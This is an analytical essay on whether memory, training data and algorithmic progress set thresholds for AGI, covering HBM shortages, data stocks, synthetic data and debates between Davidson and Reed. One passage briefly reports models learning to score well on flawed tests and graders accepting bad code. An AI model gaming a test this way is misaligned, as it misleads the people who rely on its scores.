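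Bartol and colleagues counted how many synapse sizes a person could tell apart under a microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that this is different from what a network of cells can store and reliably retrieve. Many synapses may hold copies of the same information, or hold nothing that matters. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than the facts alone require.

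Neither Landauer's figure nor the synapse figure is a requirement for AGI. Landauer's is too low to be enough, since GPT-2 had that much capacity in 2019 and was far from AGI. The synapse figure is probably too high. It is also very uncertain, because published synapse counts range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$, which implies 6 to 590 terabytes.

If AGI did need 59 terabytes in its parameters, it would have 130 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, would take about $2\times10^{30}$ FLOP, which is several hundred times today's largest training run. Compute would therefore limit the project long before storage did.

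A "mixture of experts" network can store more without so much arithmetic, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time, and its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network. But all the parameters still have to be in fast memory.

### Why long tasks need fast memory

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold them, since each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. If the model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the chips have to read that tenth from memory before they can do any arithmetic. To avoid wasting time on this, operators run many copies of the model at once and use each reading for all of them.

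Each copy also has a context, the text it is working on. For every token in the context, the model stores a set of computed numbers in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it adds a word. In a typical large design with 100 layers, the cache takes about 0.4 megabytes per token, which is 100,000 times the size of the text itself. A context of a million tokens takes about 410 gigabytes, or the memory of five H100s. Copies working on different texts can't share a cache.

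If the chips have $M$ bytes of memory in total, the parameters take $P$, and each of $T$ tokens in the context takes $k$, the number of copies that fit is

$$U=\frac{M-P}{kT}.$$

A hundred H100s have 8 terabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 1 terabyte, which leaves enough for about 1,700 copies with 10,000 tokens of context each, but only 17 copies with a million tokens each.

Bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, limits how fast the copies run. To produce each token, the chips must read the copy's whole cache. The hundred chips can read about 335 terabytes a second, so reading all of a full memory takes 24 milliseconds, and each copy produces at most about 42 tokens a second. Together, the copies produce about 70,000 tokens a second with short contexts and about 700 with long ones. Each token therefore takes a hundred times as much chip time with the long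 context, while most of the chips' capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

Engineers can shrink the cache by storing its numbers at lower precision, or by keeping only a summary of older text, at the risk of losing a detail that matters later. Even so, memory makes long tasks expensive, and an AGI would have to do work that takes people weeks. Memory therefore affects the running-cost threshold most directly, but it can also slow training, because reinforcement learning on long tasks requires the model to attempt them many times.

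### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

The fast memory on AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a specialised form of the DRAM that computers use as working memory. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said that shortages of parts such as HBM were limiting how fast AI could grow (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow," he said, adding that slower progress might be a good thing.

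The shortage has not eased since. Some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier (*The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, Hindustan Times, late 2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and all three expect the shortage to continue. SK Hynix warned in October that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects a tight market through 2028 (*Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns*, The Indian Express). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (*There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, Engadget).

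These companies profit from high prices, and their shareholders like to hear that a shortage will last, so their forecasts are somewhat less trustworthy. But customers seem to believe them. Hindustan Times reports that suppliers and buyers want contracts of up to five years, with 25 to 30 percent of the cost paid in advance.

The production figures imply that growth in HBM output will slow. The research firm Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 percent a year. HBM output can grow faster than that if HBM takes a larger share of DRAM production. According to a Samsung executive cited by Engadget, that share could rise from 20 percent in 2026 to nearly 30 percent in 2027, which would make HBM output grow about 1.8-fold. Some expect the share to reach almost 40 percent by 2029. If total capacity keeps growing at 22 percent a year, HBM output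 would grow only about 1.4-fold a year from 2027 to 2029.

This is a rough calculation. Denser chips would raise the numbers, and the new factories due from 2028 could too. But the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and it can't keep growing that much faster than memory for long unless each chip uses less memory. Memory could therefore slow compute growth about as sharply as the expected limits on chip production, and somewhat earlier.

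Taking memory from other products won't help for long. Tom's Hardware's *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* reports that AMD's technology chief expects falling PC sales to free up memory for servers. But according to Engadget, AI data centres already use about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, so taking all the rest would increase their supply by only about 43 percent, and only once. More efficient models could help more. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* notes that memory makers must consider that better designs may reduce demand before a new factory opens. They also remember the 2023 glut, which cost SK Hynix 7.73 trillion won, and are expanding in stages.

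The memory shortage slows the growth of the largest training runs and keeps long tasks expensive. It would not prevent a laboratory from building one AGI if it knew how, because a single system needs only a tiny part of the world's memory.

### Learning from experience

AI companies normally freeze a model's parameters after training. The model keeps what it works out during a task in its cache, and loses it afterwards unless it writes notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is a major obstacle to replacing human workers, who become useful over months by learning from their mistakes. Models can already complete some 16-hour tasks without learning this way, but a job involves more than a series of separate tasks.

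The space that experience takes up depends on where it is stored. A person reading 250 words a minute for a working year of 2,000 hours would read 30 million words, or 40 million tokens. As text on a disk, this takes 160 megabytes. In the cache of the example model, it takes 16 terabytes, the memory of about 200 H100s. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, the person would remember only about 14 million bits from the year, which would fit in 7 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could hold many times that amount.

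Adding new knowledge to a trained network is difficult because training on new material changes parameters that the network also uses for old material. The network can then lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Research on continual learning looks for ways to avoid this. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only those that the new facts used unusually heavily. Its score on a set of older questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they updated all the parameters. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) describes networks in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, so that new information need not overwrite everything else.

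Both groups worked with small models, and remembering new facts is much easier than getting better at a job. Notes on disk may also turn out to be good enough, since a model can search them far faster than a person can. But if AGI does need to learn from its own experience, more memory chips won't be enough. Someone would also have to find a method, and it would be hard to predict when. The improvement could then come quickly, because the storage would already be there.

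## Whether training data sets a threshold

Today's models learn mostly from text written by people. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for the first stage of training grows about fourfold a year. The largest training runs could therefore use up the good text within a few years. That would delay AGI if nothing else can replace human text, or if the data for most kinds of work doesn't exist yet. A model that learned from its own work would produce part of its own training data.

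### How much text a training run needs

A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on a little text or a smaller network on more. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance, which turned out to be about 20 tokens per parameter. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after one of the models. Putting $N=D/20$ into the formula $C\approx6ND$ gives

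$$D\approx\sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}.$$

Four times more compute therefore calls for twice as much text.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Text under the rule (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $2\times10^{25}$ | 8 trillion |
| | $10^{27}$ | 58 trillion |
| Largest run in 2026, extrapolated from GPT-4 | $3\times10^{27}$ | 100 trillion |
| | $10^{29}$ | 580 trillion |
| Largest run likely to be feasible in 2030, from Epoch AI | $2\times10^{29}$ | 820 trillion |

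Companies often use more text than this, because a smaller network trained for longer costs less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its V4 Pro model as having 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That works out at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, for which the rule gives only about 6 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind derived the rule from networks that use all their parameters for each token.

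However, the rule covers only the first stage of training. If reinforcement learning used half the compute in a $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP run, the text needed would fall from 100 to 71 trillion tokens.

### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (Epoch AI, 2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of text from the size of Google's index. The index has about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. Much of this is junk or advertising. Experiments with filtering suggested that between 10 and 40 percent was good enough to train on, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek didn't repeat any text, it has already used between a sixth and two thirds of that amount.

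Models can also learn from the same text more than once. Counting useful repeats, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032.

Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP, and 1,000 trillion are enough for $3\times10^{29}$. If compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from the first figure to the second in 3.3 years. We can therefore predict fairly well when text will run short, even though nobody knows how much text exists to within a factor of three.

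But the stock of usable text depends on current training methods, so an estimate of it may not be a hard limit. The 2022 version of the study put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that models would use all of it by 2024. Two years later, the estimate was thirty times higher. Most of the increase came from the discoveries that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text does little harm.

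Other sources of data would not extend the supply for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and private messages would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Using this data would raise obvious privacy problems, and rival companies own different parts of it. All the images on the web are equivalent to perhaps 300 trillion tokens of text and all the video to 1,350 trillion, though it isn't clear how much training on them would improve reasoning in words.

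AI companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies now spend that much on data centres, so the expense is conceivable, but text from people typing non-stop would probably be of little value.

### Getting more out of the same text

Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because a laboratory can keep making the network larger. In DeepMind's fit, the prediction error has one part that depends on the number of parameters and another that depends on the amount of data:

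$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+\frac{a}{N^{p}}+\frac{b}{D^{q}}.$$

With $D$ fixed, a larger $N$ shrinks the first fraction towards zero and leaves the second unchanged. At the balance the rule recommends, the two fractions are roughly equal, so making the network infinitely large would roughly halve the error above the floor. If data were plentiful, halving that error would take about $2^{1/0.15}\approx100$ times more compute, using the exponent of 0.15 from the same fit. Villalobos and colleagues also calculated that larger networks could provide the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of scaling before progress levelled off.

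With 300 trillion tokens, the best possible network would perform as well as one trained on plentiful text with about $3\times10^{30}$ FLOP, which is three orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest run used. A laboratory could approach this limit but not reach it, because each further improvement requires a much larger network. If AGI needed only one or two orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest run, a shortage of text would probably not prevent it.

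Repetition has a similar limit. Suppose each pass through the text is worth 90 percent of the previous one. Then $k$ passes are worth

$$\frac{1-0.9^k}{0.1}$$

passes through fresh text of the same size. Four passes are worth 3.4, ten are worth 6.5, and no number of passes is worth more than ten. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured the effect and fitted a scaling law with diminishing returns of this kind. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the law implies that repetition can make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its size. The 300 trillion tokens already include this gain, so anyone who adds it again counts it twice.

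Kim and colleagues at Stanford found that repeating training data can harm a model. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. After too many passes, the models memorised the text and predicted new text less accurately. Making the network larger eventually had the same effect. Muennighoff's formula doesn't account for this, because his group left out most of the runs in which it happened.

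Two changes fixed much of the problem. Engineers normally pull every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that the best pull for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual strength, and with it larger networks were consistently better. They also trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. This helps because networks that start from different random numbers learn different patterns.

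| Method | Best estimated error on new text | Data saved compared with the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and a larger network | 3.75 | – |
| The same with a stronger pull towards zero | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |
| The same with many networks averaged | 3.17 | 5.2-fold |

*Results with 200 million tokens. The last two rows extrapolate to unlimited compute.*

The best combination actually tested, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, used data 3.75 times as efficiently as the usual method. Running several networks for every answer takes a lot of compute, but a single small network trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 percent of the benefit.

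In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Eight averaged versions trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 percent on average, compared with 39.2 percent for one version trained on the full 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. The figure is probably too high, because they tuned their own method but used another group's settings for the comparison. On the 4-billion-token dataset, tuning and repeating the data had alone raised the score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

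A method that needs $m$ times less data lets a laboratory use $m^2$ times more compute before text runs short. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 5.2-fold reduction would therefore postpone the shortage by 2.4 years. Kim and colleagues expect the reduction to be about the same at any scale, but the largest dataset they tried had 1.6 billion tokens, making it almost 200,000 times smaller than the estimated stock of text.

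### Data that models make

In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence on training with such synthetic data as mixed. When researchers repeatedly train each new model on the previous model's output, the text becomes increasingly uniform and rare facts disappear. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

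Training on synthetic text can help a laboratory use its human text more fully, though it can't supply facts that nobody has written down. Kim and colleagues trained a network on text from an earlier network of exactly the same size, together with the original human text, and the new network was clearly better than the old one. The first network had probably missed patterns in the human text, and the second picked up some of them in addition to what the first had learned.

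Synthetic data works best when a program can check the result. A model can write a million mathematical problems with solutions, and the laboratory can keep only the correct solutions. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. In such cases the data can be better than anything people have produced.

To get the same effect in other fields, companies build environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it, together with a program that scores the model's work. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. That is still far less than they spend on compute.

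In some fields, environments can't be built quickly even with plenty of money. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds them, told Transformer that progress depends heavily on human experts. His company needs people who are exceptionally good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the company Mechanize describes each of its environments as one engineer's week of work to fix one weakness observed in a leading model.

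Building training environments for the whole economy looks feasible. If there were a thousand occupations, each needing a thousand environments, and each environment took an engineer a week to build, the work would take about 20,000 engineers a year. At $500,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, a little over 1 percent of what Wall Street expects companies to spend on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. The harder problem is knowing what a good result looks like in work that a program can't score.

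### The case that shortages only slow progress

Tom Davidson argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) that data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it. He describes three kinds of shortage, following the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. In a shortage of quantity, a laboratory has some data of a given kind, such as encyclopedia articles, but too little of it. In a shortage of quality, the demonstrations of a skill aren't good enough. In a shortage of coverage, the data leave a skill out. For example, a laboratory may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how analysts built them.

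Davidson concedes that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. The limited quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger training runs. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but very little data showing how good researchers decide which experiments to try. Skills models learn through reinforcement learning still don't seem to carry over well to other tasks. If that continues, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. Davidson doesn't estimate how long this would take. His concession matters a lot for the date of AGI because the rest of his argument starts from AI that can already do AI research.

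From then on, he expects a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI. A limited quantity of data would matter little, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

Data quality would be a bigger problem. Today a company can improve its data by paying experts to demonstrate their skills or by filtering out bad text. Once AI is better than the experts, human demonstrations can no longer improve it. AI would have to produce better ones itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result. This is harder than copying an expert, but Davidson thinks it is possible because it is often easier to set a problem and check the answer than to solve it.

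Training data covers new techniques poorly. Today's models learned current AI methods from millions of articles, forum answers and programs that use them. When AI invents a new method, no such collection will exist, and adding one paper about it to the training data would teach the next model very little. AI could write thousands of worked examples, but this would take some compute, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax".

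Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose that without a data shortage, one step of improvement takes four months and the next takes one month. If a shortage makes every step 50 percent longer, the steps take six months and six weeks, so the second is still four times faster than the first. Forethought calls this a one-time slowdown, and Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the whole process.

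The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same from step to step. In his example, it would have to quadruple to stop the acceleration, which seems unlikely. But if the second step was going to take 3.6 months instead of one, an 11 percent increase would be enough. An increase is plausible because synthetic data works best when mixed with human text, which would become less relevant with each new technique. Laboratories could offset this if AI also became better at learning from few examples, as Davidson expects.

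A reader of the essay raised a related doubt. Researchers in a fast-moving field have to learn from a handful of recent results to keep choosing good experiments. If AI has to learn as efficiently as people before it can do the same, the acceleration might not start until then.

### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Davidson estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more driving to train its self-driving cars. People therefore show that general intelligence doesn't require hundreds of trillions of tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates people's sample efficiency, because they also learn from sight and touch, and because evolution prepared the brain before birth.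 It still makes a fixed data threshold hard to defend, since a better learning method could lower the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

Nobody knows how fast sample efficiency is improving. Many of the gains that forecasters attribute to better algorithms may come from better data. Davidson admits this, and he is unsure whether AI trained from scratch will ever match people. He expects one of several other routes to work, such as better learning within a model's context, or synthetic data based on a few real examples.

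He also expects a method developed inside a data centre to work outside it. Trained networks transfer badly, and one that has mastered chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. The network design behind today's language models, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain didn't evolve to do string theory, yet some people learn it. AI companies could test this directly by developing a method on programming and mathematics, then seeing how quickly it learns accounting software or a confusing government computer system.

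These examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer to new fields, but weaker evidence that a system can learn a new field from little data. AlphaZero had to play millions of new games to learn Go, which took hours because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. Nobody can simulate most jobs that way. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that a similar cycle of practice and improvement took decades on real roads. The human brain is the better precedent, since people do learn new fields from little data.

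Davidson thinks that once AI can learn efficiently, the data for ordinary jobs could be ready in months. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of each job. A person could read 40 million tokens in a working year, so this comes to about 13 billion tokens per job. That is far fewer than the trillions that models now train on, but Kim and colleagues got a large improvement in mathematics from 4 billion.

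However, 300 years of experience recorded over the same four months can't include a complete two-year project. AI could watch the beginning of one project and the end of another, but it would rarely see how a decision worked out. This may not matter much for learning the work of a surgeon or an accountant, but it would matter for learning to run a drug trial or a company. Recording more people over those four months would not help.

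Companies might also refuse to share their records, since a competitor could then buy an AI with their expertise. Davidson replies that the AI company could pay them more than the expertise earns, or promise to use each company's data only for that company's systems. Once one firm in an industry agreed, the others would be under pressure to follow. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the feedback loop.

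### The case that the data doesn't exist

Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, rejects that timetable. His essay is about AI that is far better than people, but most of the argument applies to AGI too. He thinks nobody gets good at a task without practising it, and that for most tasks AI companies have no relevant data to train on, so even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency wouldn't help.

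There is plenty of text about most jobs, but it describes the work instead of recording it. Reed compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary but no games. Programming is an exception because code is the work itself, and public archives contain billions of lines of it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, meaning that no public archive shows how founders persuade investors. His argument fits the record so far, since models have improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where they can practise and a program can check the result.

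He doubts that AI could simulate the missing practice. A simulation of a negotiation is only as good as its model of the other side, and an AI that doesn't yet understand negotiation can't tell whether the model is right, so it would learn to score well on its own tests. Something like this already happens in programming. Reed says the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepts. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until a company offers it.

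Bradley similarly warns against assuming that AI can keep improving inside a laboratory without anything from outside. Reed extends this warning to sample efficiency. Researchers need a varied supply of unfamiliar work to find out which of two learning methods handles it better, and he thinks they can get that supply only by using AI across the economy.

Reed is most convincing about skills that depend on other people's reactions or on slow results, and less so when he treats the relevant data as nonexistent. Someone starting a new job also has no record of doing it, but can do most of it with general knowledge and a few weeks of practice. If AI could learn like that, it could gather the missing data for many jobs in weeks or months. Reed admits that his claim about what data the companies have is partly a guess. Davidson agrees that AI needs real data to learn real jobs. The two differ mainly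 on whether a laboratory can find an efficient learning method before it has those data.

Reed told Transformer that the delays would add up to several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

### One arrival or many

Davidson argues that AI will first become very good at AI research and related digital work, then learn most other jobs within about a year, so AGI will arrive broadly and fairly suddenly. Reed argues that AI will master one field after another, as companies use it in each field and collect the data. David Hugh-Jones, in his newsletter *Wyclif's Dust*, also expects AI to advance slowly, one field at a time. He suggests separating "cognitive AGI", which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI",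 which can do every job as well as a person. The two would arrive perhaps a year apart on Davidson's account, and much further apart on Reed's.

Arrival by field would make progress gradual, but it could also make much of it predictable. Suppose that cognitive work consists of $n$ fields, and that AI masters each one independently with a hazard rate of $\lambda$ a year. The average wait until it has mastered $m$ of them is

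$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-m+1}\right).$$

With 100 fields and a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, AI masters half of them after 3.4 years on average, 90 of them after 11.3 years, and all of them after 26 years. The standard deviation is five years for the date AI masters any one field, but only six months for half of the fields, about a year and a half for 90, and more than six years for all 100. Whether "virtually any cognitive task" means 90 fields or all 100 therefore changes the average date by almost fifteen years.

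The fields aren't really independent, because a single advance in sample efficiency would speed up all of them. If AGI depends on such an advance, most fields could follow within a year or two of each other, and the date would be as hard to predict as the advance itself. A laboratory that found a method as efficient as human learning would already have perhaps 100,000 times as much text as it needed. It would lack only records of work that nobody has written down, and how suddenly AGI arrived would depend on how long those took to collect.

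## How better algorithms move the thresholds

A better learning method would lower both the compute and the data that AGI needs, so any resource threshold holds only for the methods of a particular year. If AGI would take $10^{29}$ FLOP to train today and methods became three times more efficient each year, it would take about $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP in five years. The largest training runs already use more than that. How predictably the threshold falls depends on whether methods improve steadily or through rare ideas.

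### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is about a 2.8-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the compute requirement for image classifiers halved about every nine months.

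Ho and colleagues got their rate by adding progress over time to a scaling law. In a simplified form,

$$L=L_\infty+A\,(a^{t}C)^{-\alpha},$$

where $t$ is the number of years since a chosen start and $a$ is the yearly gain in efficiency. They looked for the gain that best explained the results of models from different years. A simpler approach is to choose one level of ability and record how much compute successive models needed to reach it.

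In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho compares his estimate with later ones, including one by Aaron Scher and another from his own group.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho's group, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

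*The last two ranges are 80 percent intervals and the others are 95 percent intervals. Ho's 2024 range is wider than the original because it uses updated data.*

The ranges are so wide because there is little good data. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. Estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would become 244 million times more efficient in a year.

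The statistical approach has a different weakness because it assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the improvements all developers share amounted to only 7.5-fold, over a period when frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in how much compute they needed for the same result.

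The disagreement over how fast methods improve matters less than it seems if we already know how far away AGI is. Suppose AGI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest run, and physical compute grows fivefold a year. Supply would reach the requirement in 4 years if methods improve twofold a year, in 2.4 years if they improve tenfold, and in 1.7 years if they improve fiftyfold.

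The rate of algorithmic progress matters more to a forecaster who starts from an old compute requirement, such as Cotra's anchors, which assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, today's largest training run is equivalent to about $3\times10^{30}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it is equivalent to more than $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP, which is enough for her genome anchor and close to her medium-horizon anchor. Since AGI hasn't arrived, anyone who accepts the faster rate should give more weight to the higher anchors, or doubt that compute alone is enough.

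### Better algorithms or better data?

Part of this progress comes from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using many combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per model and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

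That is much slower than threefold a year, but the experiment left out synthetic data and any secret methods, and some design changes help only in larger models. Patel and Han also think many design improvements matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. Without them, a bigger network may become unstable or run out of memory, making the extra compute useless.

The measured gain also depends on the test. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, with the older Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. The benchmarks are more relevant because they test abilities people would want from AGI, but they may overstate how much better the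 newer model is at learning in general.

Some gains also reduce only the compute needed to repeat what another model can already do. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities while using 3 percent of its training compute. Because the larger model has to be trained first, distillation could greatly reduce the compute needed to train a second AGI without bringing the first one any closer.

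### Rare ideas can produce steady progress

Progress in algorithms usually looks gradual when measured. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 study by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and other problems. The study found that algorithms contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware did, mostly through small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

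However, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that a smooth curve can come from very few ideas. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They varied one part of a small language model at a time, such as the method for adjusting parameters or recording the order of words. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the change of network design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

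Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with compute. Before 2017, a leading design for language models was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text in order and carries forward a summary of what came before. Its replacement, the Transformer, can draw directly on any earlier token in its context, and nearly all of today's language models use it. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes, along with a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017.

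The older and newer Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, but the LSTM improved more slowly. The exponent $\alpha$ in the scaling law was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If we set their errors equal, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

$$C^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C^{0.39},$$

where $C$ is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

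When results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, switching to an early Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule gives another 3.7-fold by correcting earlier advice, which put too much compute into larger networks and too little into data. Correcting that mistake also helps more in large runs. All the other improvements together add only 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same changes could give as little as a 20-fold gain.

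A single idea from 2017, the Transformer, could have produced years of apparently steady progress because laboratories kept using it with more compute. A series of ever larger modern models would seem to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no yearly gain when compared with ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore assuming either that the Transformer will keep producing gains or that somebody will find another such idea.

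The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent can lower the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or raise it to about 36,000-fold. Scale also can't explain everything. Ho points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

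### Discoveries that become easier with more compute

More compute makes a method easier to discover if the method works much better at large scale. Suppose a rough first version of the Transformer wastes nine tenths of its compute. At the smaller scale in the experiment, where a good version is 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the rough one looks slightly worse than an LSTM. With about 27 times more compute, the rough version is almost three times as efficient as an LSTM, which makes its promise obvious. Compute grows that much in less than two and a half years at the 4.1-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

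Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes the same argument about the present. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a very badly built one would now easily beat an LSTM, perhaps with 100 times its efficiency instead of 1,000 times. The yearly chance of discovering a scale-dependent method like this rises with compute, so its discovery date is less random than that of an idea that is equally useful at every scale.

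More compute can also reveal methods that would have looked worthless in small experiments. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. Laboratories therefore have to run expensive tests. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI reportedly used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

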